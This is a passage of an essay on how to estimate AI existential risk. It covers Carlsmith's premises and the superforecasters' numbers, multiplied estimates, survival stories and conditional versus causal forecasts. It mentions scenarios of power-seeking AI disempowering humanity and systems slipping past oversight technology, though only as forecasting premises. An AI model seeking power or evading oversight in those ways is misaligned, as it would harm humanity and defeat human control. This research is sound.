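For AI risk, Lohn would record three numbers per expert: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). Policymakers would get these numbers by asking experts not only the usual question about probability, but also how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

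This can change what a disagreement seems to be about. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief, 0.0005. The sceptics' numbers might be C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group's C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. In that case the groups would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it. (Nobody asked them, so this is just a possibility. Lohn thinks it more likely that their Beliefs differ as well.)

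The difficulties begin when Lohn combines experts' judgments. Suppose that two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, their judgments conflict, and competing rules handle the conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

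Lohn admits that the variety of rules is a serious shortcoming, that some of them have paradoxical results, and that experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities. His questions would still be worth asking in the worked example, because they would let an alignment researcher say that their 0.8 rests on almost no evidence, which the number alone doesn't show. But his rules combine several experts' answers to the same question. They don't show how an economist's answer about deployment bears on an alignment researcher's answer, so someone would still have to supply the conditional estimates.

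### Carlsmith's six premises

Bates took the steps for the survey from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which is probably the best-known attempt to estimate AI risk by multiplying. Carlsmith asked whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and split the question into six premises. They belong to several fields:

1. *Timelines.* By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation (machine learning and forecasting).
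2. *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build them (economics).
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy (alignment research).
4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do at least a trillion dollars of damage (alignment research, but also economics, since it depends on what companies deploy and where).
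5. *Disempowerment.* This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (security studies and political science).
6. *Catastrophe.* Losing power in this way amounts to an existential catastrophe (ethics).

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the calculation is an ordinary use of the chain rule:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith therefore reported a risk of about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. The form of the calculation is sound, but the numbers are hard to supply. The person estimating the fifth premise, for instance, needs to understand how states and armies respond to threats, and also has to assume four things about AI and the companies that build it.

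The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the study. The forecasters read the report and answered alone, then used a shared platform to challenge one another and revise their numbers. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. The published result for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

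| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Reported overall risk | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' reported risk of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, because the 1% is the median of their forecasts for the overall risk, and the median of several products generally differs from the product of several medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, another gives 0.2 and 0.8, and a third gives 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each premise is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But the forecasters' own products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and the median of those is 0.16, which is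 four times as high.

Some forecasters' overall figures may also have differed from the product of their own premise probabilities. The individual numbers Carlsmith published predate the group discussion, so we can't tell from them which explanation accounts for the 1%.

In two supplementary answers, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which matches neither the 1% nor the 0.2%. The estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because this one covers 130 more years and AGI is defined differently from the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. But Carlsmith doubts that the definitions differ enough to explain a 40% chance of AGI and an 80% chance of those systems by the same date. A reader could therefore reasonably quote any of three numbers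 as the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, and the highest is twelve times the lowest.

Comparing the premises one by one is more useful than any of the totals. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the three premises closest to AI and the AI industry, and their figures for those three alone would have doubled his estimate. Their total was lower than his because of their figures for the last three premises, above all disempowerment, where their figure is an eighth of his. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether societies can contain a dangerous AI system, which is a question for people who study security and politics at least as much as for AI researchers.

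The product also depends on an ethical judgment. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, their product would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%, even if they expected the same events. One reason Carlsmith gave for not deferring to them on this last premise was that it involves ethics. He moved only slightly towards their numbers overall, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and forecasters have less of a track record on questions this far ahead.

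### Is multiplying stages a fallacy?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that estimates like these tend to be too low. He uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each one a probability, and multiplying until the outcome looks unlikely.

His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would get through the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

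Yudkowsky distinguishes three errors:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities, or try to use conditional ones and don't adjust them enough. It is hard to imagine being surprised four times and to work out what you would then believe.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. With enough stages, this can make anything look unlikely. If 24 things must all go right and each has a 95% chance, given the ones before it, the product is 29%. To reach 90%, each would need a probability of about 99.6%, which most people would hesitate to give.

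The earlier example, in which the stages' shared probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, shows how much failing to adjust can matter. Before anything happens, each of the six stages has a probability of 0.5. After four have happened, the shared probability is almost certainly 0.8, and the chance that both remaining stages happen is about 64%. Silver's 50% could have been a sensible answer for each stage considered separately, but much too low for the fifth and sixth after the first four had happened.

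However, one forecast about one election is weak evidence for a general fallacy, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Some participants in forecasting tournaments have also said that the best forecasters there routinely broke questions into stages.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He wanted to see how the method performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

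Another reader defended Yudkowsky's point about conditioning. If a long run of steps in cryonics went well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, and that would make most of the later steps more likely too. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust about 30 probabilities accordingly.

Nobody disputes the chain rule. If the stages are necessary and the probabilities are truly conditional, multiplying them is correct, even if the product is low. One reader parodied the argument that such multi-stage estimates are fallacious. The reader estimated the chance of getting each of six successive conditional probabilities right (90%, 80%, 70% and so on), then multiplied these to conclude that a six-stage estimate has only an 8% chance of being correct.

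Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made both kinds of criticism when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he also thought the stages should lead to survival instead of catastrophe, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The choice of outcome matters a great deal if people tend to give middling probabilities. Six stages at 50% each give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe if they lead to catastrophe, and a 98.4% chance if they lead to survival.

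Soares used fewer stages. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for a premise like alignment difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe given those two, which multiply to about 77%. Having fewer stages avoids the fallacy, but the last 95% covers deployment, security, politics and ethics together, so no specialist can check it.

### What the reviewers' correlated answers show

A dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to 77% (Soares). A critic of multiplied estimates found that the reviewers' answers were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs among the six premises. Reviewers who gave a high number for one premise tended to give high numbers for the others. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. The critic took this as an illustration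 that people underestimate how strongly the premises depend on one another, but conceded that it was very weak evidence.

The 0.4% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 15 coefficients come from the same few people, so they are not separate trials, and a single trait such as general pessimism would push all of them up. The evidence is also weaker because Soares hadn't given a number for each premise. The critic divided his two 95% figures evenly among the last five, which guaranteed that one reviewer would be very high on all of them.

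The larger problem is that correlation across people's answers is different from dependence between events. An optimist might give every premise 0.2 and a pessimist might give every premise 0.8. Their answers would correlate perfectly, but both could think the premises were independent. Conversely, if all the reviewers agreed that the premises were strongly dependent and gave identical conditional estimates, their answers wouldn't correlate at all. Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so their probabilities should already reflect any dependence between the events.

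The correlation does matter to a reader who has to combine the reviewers' answers without knowing who is right. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, twice as much. The same effect appears in Bates's survey.

A better argument for the critic's conclusion doesn't depend on the coefficients. One broad assumption can affect a person's answers to several premises. Someone who expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly will probably think both that alignment is difficult and that an AI system could take power before anyone reacted. If alignment turns out to be difficult, that is some evidence for the broad assumption, and so for disempowerment. A reviewer who is sceptical about sudden jumps has to imagine being wrong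 about them when answering the later question about disempowerment, which is easy to forget.

One reviewer, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, seems to have been somewhat aware of this. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, and he mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. He may have distrusted his own conditional estimates or had other routes to catastrophe in mind.

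Giving each premise to a different specialist would stop one person's general optimism or pessimism from affecting all six, but it would not make it any easier to condition on the earlier premises. The security specialist who answers the fifth premise would have to work out what the four earlier events imply, and the surprising ones would be outside their field.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

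Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might avoid destruction. Their period is a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction. They describe four "survival stories":

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
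- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Destruction requires all four to fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each story, the chain rule gives:

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

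The conditions make it unnecessary to decide how to classify overlapping cases. If scientific barriers would have stopped AI anyway, a ban doesn't change the result, because the probability of a ban applies only to futures without such barriers.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
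| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each story. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the total is very uncertain but hard to get below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them must still think that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working if they fail. (They also consider a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%.)

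Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that there may be other ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, most of them misaligned, and keep one another in check so that none could destroy humanity. If the list of survival stories is incomplete, multiplying their probabilities of failure overestimates the risk, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. An argument like Carlsmith's covers only one route to catastrophe and so provides a lower bound. Dung recommends making both estimates. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

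In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are willing to add a fifth story for competing AI systems, but they doubt that it changes much. Someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list the usual reasons for staying away (illness, a better party, no babysitter) and do fairly well, even though the list is incomplete. But people have a lot of experience with parties, and nobody has seen whether a species survives the arrival of superhuman AI. Dung's bounds also have a weakness, since they hold only if the numbers in them are right. If the probabilities of the premises are all set too high, the "lower bound" may be well above the true risk.

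*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that adding a general category for unknown survival stories doesn't solve the problem. For the moderate optimist, one extra story with a 50% chance halves the risk to about 3.1%. If the category contains four such stories, the risk falls to about 0.4%. The evidence doesn't determine how many unknown stories to count, so the estimated risk can be almost as low as anyone likes. Yudkowsky's point about adding stages applies here, with each added stage being a way to survive.

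Grossi's main objection is that the success of oversight may depend on the success of alignment. The best way to oversee very powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which works only if those are aligned. If half of the possible success of oversight comes from such methods, a failure of alignment lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's risk then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%, an increase of half (Grossi says a third). If the possible success is instead divided equally among methods that need aligned AI, methods that amount to a ban and methods that need neither, the risk rises to 10.4%.

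These figures depend on dividing the methods equally. Grossi's only basis for doing so is a principle of treating unknown cases alike, which he acknowledges is controversial. He shows how easily someone can write down 50% for a conditional question after thinking only about the unconditional one. He doesn't object to the formula itself, which already uses the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed.

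Cappelen and colleagues say that the difficulties facing each story are structurally independent of the others, but they also describe an important link. Success at oversight in the short run can make a ban less likely, because accidents may be what persuades governments to ban dangerous research. In one of their scenarios, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans anything, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

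Grossi links the same two stories through a failed ban. After an accident, governments try to ban advanced AI, and research loses its funding. The ban fails, and a powerful system emerges anyway, largely by improving itself. Researchers might have been able to control it if they had kept up their work, but their methods are now years out of date. The formula counts both this future and one in which nobody attempted a ban as "not C", and it uses a single probability for oversight in both.

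## Why a conditional estimate depends on how its condition comes about

The alignment researcher in the worked example has also given one probability for several different futures. Deployment could be slow because a law limits it, because AI turns out to be unprofitable, or because an accident has frightened everyone. The prospects for alignment are probably different in each case:

- If a law is the cause, it may also make companies admit outside evaluators or spend more on safety, so the extra time is likely to go towards alignment.
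- If AI is unprofitable, companies will have less money for research of every kind, including safety research.
- If there has been an accident, people will take alignment more seriously, but the accident is also evidence that alignment is harder than they thought.

### The weights inside a conditional estimate

Let C₁ to Cₙ be the possible causes of slow deployment, defined so that exactly one of them applies. Then

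P(A|S) = P(A|S and C₁) × P(C₁|S) + … + P(A|S and Cₙ) × P(Cₙ|S)

By the law of total probability, the conditional estimate P(A|S) is an average of the estimates for the separate causes, weighted by how likely each cause is if deployment is slow (S). An alignment researcher is well placed to estimate P(A|S and C₁), but the weights depend on politics and economics. Anyone who gives a number for P(A|S) has assumed some weights, perhaps without noticing.

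To see how much this can matter, drop the assumption that regulation makes no further difference to alignment once deployment pace is known. Suppose that slow deployment helps only if there is also strong regulation:

- P(A|S and R) = 0.9
- P(A|S and not R) = 0.5
- If deployment is fast, the probability is 0.5 with or without regulation.

The weights follow from what the policy specialist and the economist have already said. Strong regulation and slow deployment occur together with probability 0.3, and slow deployment has a probability of 0.4, so P(R|S) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. This gives

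P(A|S) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

So the alignment researcher's 0.8 was correct. But imagine another researcher who agrees with all these figures about alignment and is more cynical about governments, giving only a 0.25 chance that strong regulation is in place if deployment is slow. This researcher reports 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. Combining that with the economist's numbers gives P(A) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The chance of failure rises from 38% to 46% because of a political belief, and anyone comparing the two researchers' answers would think they disagreed about alignment.

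Nobody can correct the 0.6 afterwards, even if the researcher discloses using a weight of 0.25, because many pairs of numbers give 0.6 at that weight. For example, the pair could be 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.6. With the correct weight of 0.75, the first pair gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.6.

It is easy to work out how large the error in the overall forecast will be. It is the probability of the condition, times the error in the weight, times the difference the cause makes:

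0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08

If regulation changed the prospects for alignment under slow deployment by only 5 percentage points instead of 40, the same political mistake would shift the forecast by one point. So the problem is serious only when the causes have very different consequences and people are unsure which cause is at work, and both conditions seem likely to hold for AI.

Weights also go out of date. In the original example, nobody else had to give a new estimate when the policy specialist raised P(R) from 0.5 to 0.8. Here, the same change raises P(R|S) from 0.75 to 0.92, so P(A|S) rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and the correct P(A) is about 0.69. The alignment researcher has learned nothing new about alignment but still needs to update P(A|S).

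### A correct forecast that gives the wrong effect

Suppose the alignment researcher does get the weights right and reports 0.8. The overall forecast is then 62%, which is correct. (It turns out not to need the screening-off assumption, as long as 0.8 is the right average.) A legislator, though, will want to know how much the law would help, and the natural way to find out is to chain the specialists' answers together through deployment pace. That gives the original example's 68% with strong regulation and 56% without it, so the law seems to add 12 points. But the 0.8 is an average over futures with and without the law, and this calculation uses it for both. Using 0.9 with the law and 0.5 without it gives a different answer:

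With strong regulation: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Without it: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50

| Method | With the law | Without it | Difference | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining through the average of 0.8 | 68% | 56% | 12 points | 62% |
| Separate estimates for each cause | 74% | 50% | 24 points | 62% |

Chaining makes the future with the law look six points worse than it is, and the future without it six points better. The two futures are equally likely, so the errors cancel in the total, which makes the mistake hard to catch. Even if we could run history a thousand times and confirm that alignment succeeded in 62% of the runs, we would have no reason to suspect an error. But chaining understates the law's effect by 12 points, so a legislator who relied on it and would support the law only if it added at least 20 points would vote against it.

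### Learning that deployment is slow and making it slow

The 24 points are the difference between the conditional probabilities P(A|R) and P(A|not R). They measure how much more hopeful someone should be about alignment after learning that the law passed than after learning that it didn't. A legislator needs to know how much passing the law would change the probability of alignment, which can be a different number.

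The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin might reduce the risk a little.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(A|do(S)) for the probability of A if someone *intervenes* to make S true. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that an intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves everything else working as before. P(A|do(S)) differs from the ordinary conditional probability P(A|S) when something influences both the variable and the outcome, as wealth does in the vitamin D example.

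In the extended example, regulation influences both deployment pace and alignment. Learning that deployment is slow raises the probability of strong regulation from 0.5 to 0.75, and that is good news for alignment. Someone who slowed deployment by means that had nothing to do with regulation would get no such news. The probability of strong regulation would still be 0.5, so

P(A|do(S)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

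This is again an average, but the weights are now P(R) and P(not R). Both 0.8 and 0.7 are good answers to "how likely is alignment to succeed if deployment is slow?", so a specialist asked this has to guess which one the questioner wants.

A joint distribution doesn't settle the matter, although every ordinary conditional probability follows from it. As *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains, the effect of an intervention depends on what causes what, and probabilities alone don't contain that information. The extended example shows this well, because at least three causal stories fit all eight of its joint probabilities:

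| Causal story | Success if the legislature passes the law | Success if it doesn't | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law slows deployment | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
| Slow deployment gives legislators time to pass the law | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The law slows deployment, and accidents make the law more likely | 77% | 47% | 30 points |

In the second story, passing the law does not change the pace of deployment, so the probability of slow deployment stays at 0.4 and the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. This is a real possibility because AI already develops too fast for most governments to keep up.

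In the third story, suppose an accident has a 50% chance of happening, and the legislature passes the law with probability 0.8 after an accident and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose also that an accident is a sign of harder alignment problems, which lower the chance of success by 10 points whatever the legislature does. With the law, the chance of success is then 72% after an accident and 82% without one. Without the law, it is 42% and 52%. The law adds 30 points either way. But the legislature mostly acts when alignment is going badly, so the chance of success averages 74% in futures with the law and 50% in futures without it. That 24-point gap understates the law's benefit. If the problems behind accidents lowered the chance of success by much more, a helpful law could even look harmful.

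An alignment researcher can't tell a legislator which row of the table to use, because the right row depends on why legislatures pass AI laws and how those laws affect companies.

### Several ways to bring about the same thing

Pearl's notation doesn't remove the original difficulty, because there may be several ways of making deployment slow. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines use the example of cholesterol. One kind, LDL, causes heart disease, and another, HDL, prevents it. Suppose researchers know only about total cholesterol and want to predict the effect of setting it to a medium level. They could do so with high HDL and low LDL, or with low HDL and high LDL. In the paper's made-up numbers, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

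Spirtes and Scheines think there are three honest answers to the researchers' question: the whole range, an average weighted by how likely each method is, or "can't tell". Giving just one of the two numbers would be misleading, and they point out that a randomised trial would do that. Its result would depend on which diet or drug the trial used, and no one could tell this from the data.

The effect of slow deployment, like that of total cholesterol, depends on how it comes about. A law that makes companies wait for safety tests and a tax that makes AI too expensive to sell might slow deployment equally but have very different effects on alignment. In the extended example, an alignment researcher who wanted to give the whole range would say "between 0.5 and 0.9".

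The ambiguity is harmless if every way of bringing about the condition has the same effect. LeRoy (2015), in *Implementation-Neutral Causation*, calls causation "implementation neutral" in that case. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, only total cholesterol matters, and a medium level leads to heart disease with probability 0.3 however people reach it. In the original worked example, too, the reason deployment was slow made no difference to alignment, so the alignment researcher could safely say 0.8 without knowing any politics.

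The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that it is too vague to ask how many deaths obesity causes, because the effect of losing weight may depend on whether people exercise or have liposuction. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard is too strict, because it would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which they have done with a lot of success. The objection seems fair for a first look at a question. If nearly every way of slowing deployment helped alignment, that would be worth knowing before anyone had worked out the details. But a legislator choosing a particular law needs to know how that way of slowing deployment would affect alignment.

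### The debate over conditional prediction markets

People have argued about this problem most thoroughly in connection with prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a *conditional* market, everyone gets their money back if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to make decisions, a system he calls *futarchy*. Voters would decide what they want, traders would bet on how much of it each policy would bring if adopted, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price.

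The prices are conditional estimates, so the same question applies to them as to an alignment researcher's 0.8. Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, used the example of estimating the chance of war with and without a troop movement, and listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), Anders_H made the general case against using such prices to make decisions.

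A 2022 prediction market shows how conditional estimates can mislead. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by Dynomight, discussed the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Prices implied a chance of 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought a no-fly zone probably would make nuclear war more likely, by causing clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people knew, and aggressive leaders might have taken other dangerous steps. The 18% therefore partly reflected traders' guesses about why NATO would declare a no-fly zone.

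Hanson's usual answer is to let market prices determine the decision, so that nobody's hidden motives affect it. Dynomight argued in a 2025 essay that this doesn't work either, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that the side is heads. When trading ends, whoever runs the market flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

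Coin A is the better choice. But suppose traders find out what kind of coin B is before the market closes. Someone who has paid 90 cents for a coin B contract makes 10 cents if the coin always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, nobody flips it, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. The buyer can't lose, so the price rises well above 59 cents. Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, ran this experiment and revealed what kind of coin B was a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B rose to about 90%.

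Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this while the market still refunds bets on the options it rejects. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the market flips coin B but disagree completely about how the coin would have landed in cases where the market rejects it. Both get the same refund in those cases, so they will pay the same price, and the price can't show which of them is right about the coin.

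In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the prices in the coin example were badly biased. He argued that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. His remedy is to leave no time for new information. Officials would announce the moment of decision just beforehand and let people with inside knowledge trade. If nobody knows the right moment in advance, there can be a market at every possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. Prices in Bailey's experiment did become accurate at the end, once everyone knew about coin B.

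Both sides accept that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but they disagree about how often this happens. Hanson writes in *Decision Selection Bias* that the estimates differ only when decisions draw on information that isn't in the prices. He tried a range of cases in which a board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive and found that the resulting bias rarely changed which option looked better.

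*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues the opposite, that markets can produce the bias without any outside information. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on an enormous bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only when the economy was strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. Contracts that pay out if the bull goes ahead are then worth more, so the market approves it. The market could likewise reject a bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. The argument depends on traders sharing a belief about what approval means, and there is little evidence that they would. The essay cites internal markets at the car maker Ford, where traders were too optimistic about product features that management might or might not test, but that optimism could have other explanations.

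For AI policy, the conditions Hanson asks for are unlikely to hold. A legislature considering an AI law will learn a lot between the forecast and the vote, including how alignment is going. The forecasting company FutureSearch finds that conditional forecasts are more likely to reflect causes when one specific person will make the decision soon. With a committee, forecasters start to reason about what state of the world would have led to the decision. Slow deployment is even further from this ideal because it is the combined result of choices by many companies, customers and governments.

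### Deciding at random

Making some decisions at random is a reliable way to get causal estimates from a market. If a coin flip determines whether a policy goes ahead, the decision isn't evidence of anything else, such as the decision-maker's motives or inside information. Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker can do anything, including following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision.

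Traders might not bother with a market that will probably refund them. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes markets on whether scientific findings would hold up if the studies were repeated, with larger payouts to make up for the likely refunds. If each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, payouts on the repeated studies are 20 times as large, so honest predictions are worth as much on average as if every study were repeated. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests a chance as low as 0.1%, with payouts a thousand times as large.

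Critics reply that such a scheme is open to manipulation. Suppose bets count only 1% of the time, and in the other 99% officials give a contract to the company with the better price four times out of five. A bad company can then push up its own price at very little risk. By the parasitism essay's calculation, it could profitably stake almost 160 times the contract's value. This is a serious practical problem, but it is separate from the original one, because honest traders would still be betting on the decision's effect.

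It is easy to choose at random which studies to repeat, but no legislature will decide at random whether to pass an AI law. Specialists have an advantage over markets because they can answer hypothetical questions. Someone can ask an alignment researcher to imagine that a coin flip decided whether the law would pass, and the researcher then has no reason to treat the law passing as a sign that alignment is going badly. But no result will ever show whether the answer was right, because the coin flip won't happen.

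### Writing the cause into the condition

The most direct remedy is to include the cause in the question by asking the alignment researcher for P(A|S and R) and P(A|S and not R) instead of P(A|S). In the extended example, the two answers are 0.9 and 0.5. The policy specialist's and economist's existing numbers provide the weights. Each specialist then stays closer to their own field, and whoever combines the answers can work out both the overall forecast and the effect of the law, if they also know which causal story is right.

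However, each yes-or-no detail doubles the number of conditions, so k details give 2^k conditions. Besides strong regulation, it may matter whether there has been an accident, whether AI is profitable, or whether China has slowed down too.

| Yes-or-no details | Conditions to consider | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
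| 10 | 1,024 | 171 hours |

These figures cover only slow deployment, and including fast deployment doubles them again. The answers probably get worse as well, because the researcher has to imagine a very specific future unlike anything anyone has seen. With ten details, the average condition has less than a 0.1% chance of coming true if deployment is slow.

Some conditions can share an answer. In the extended example, regulation makes no difference if deployment is fast, so the alignment researcher needs to give three numbers instead of four. The researcher can also leave out any detail that barely affects alignment. If a detail changes the chance of success by at most two percentage points, even a completely wrong weight can't move P(A|S) by more than two points. An alignment researcher can often judge how much a detail matters, but may not think of it if it comes from politics or economics.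 A shared written scenario fixes many details at once for all the specialists, but their answers then apply only to that scenario.

Adding details to a comparison can also hide the effect it is meant to measure. Dynomight considers running four markets instead of two, so that traders bet on a company's share price with and without a new chief executive, and with and without a recession. Dynomight doesn't recommend this, because one has to include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome and leave out anything that the decision itself influences. If the law slows deployment, the comparison should therefore leave out deployment pace. A legislator who compared futures with and without the law would find a difference of 40 points if deployment was slow in both, and no difference if it was fast in both. The law's actual effect would be 24 points, because it also makes slow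 deployment more likely.

Adding causes has no natural stopping point. P(A|S and R) is an average over the reasons for strong regulation. In the story about accidents, the 0.9 is a weighted average of 0.88 for laws that follow an accident and 0.98 for laws that don't, so an alignment researcher who knows that deployment is slow because of a law still needs a view about why the legislature passed it.

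## Whether a specialist's authority extends to a conditional claim

Someone who combines the specialists' answers has to take the alignment researcher's 0.8 largely on trust. Trusting experts about their own subject is usually sensible, but the 0.8 also depends on a view about why deployment would be slow, and the researcher has no special knowledge of that. Philosophers have studied both what it means to adopt another person's probabilities and what goes wrong when experts answer questions outside their field.

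### Information and judgment

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, which discusses how beliefs should follow objective chances, the philosopher Ned Hall (2004) distinguishes two reasons to trust an expert. A *database expert* has more information than you do, while an *analyst expert* is better than you at judging how strongly one claim supports another.

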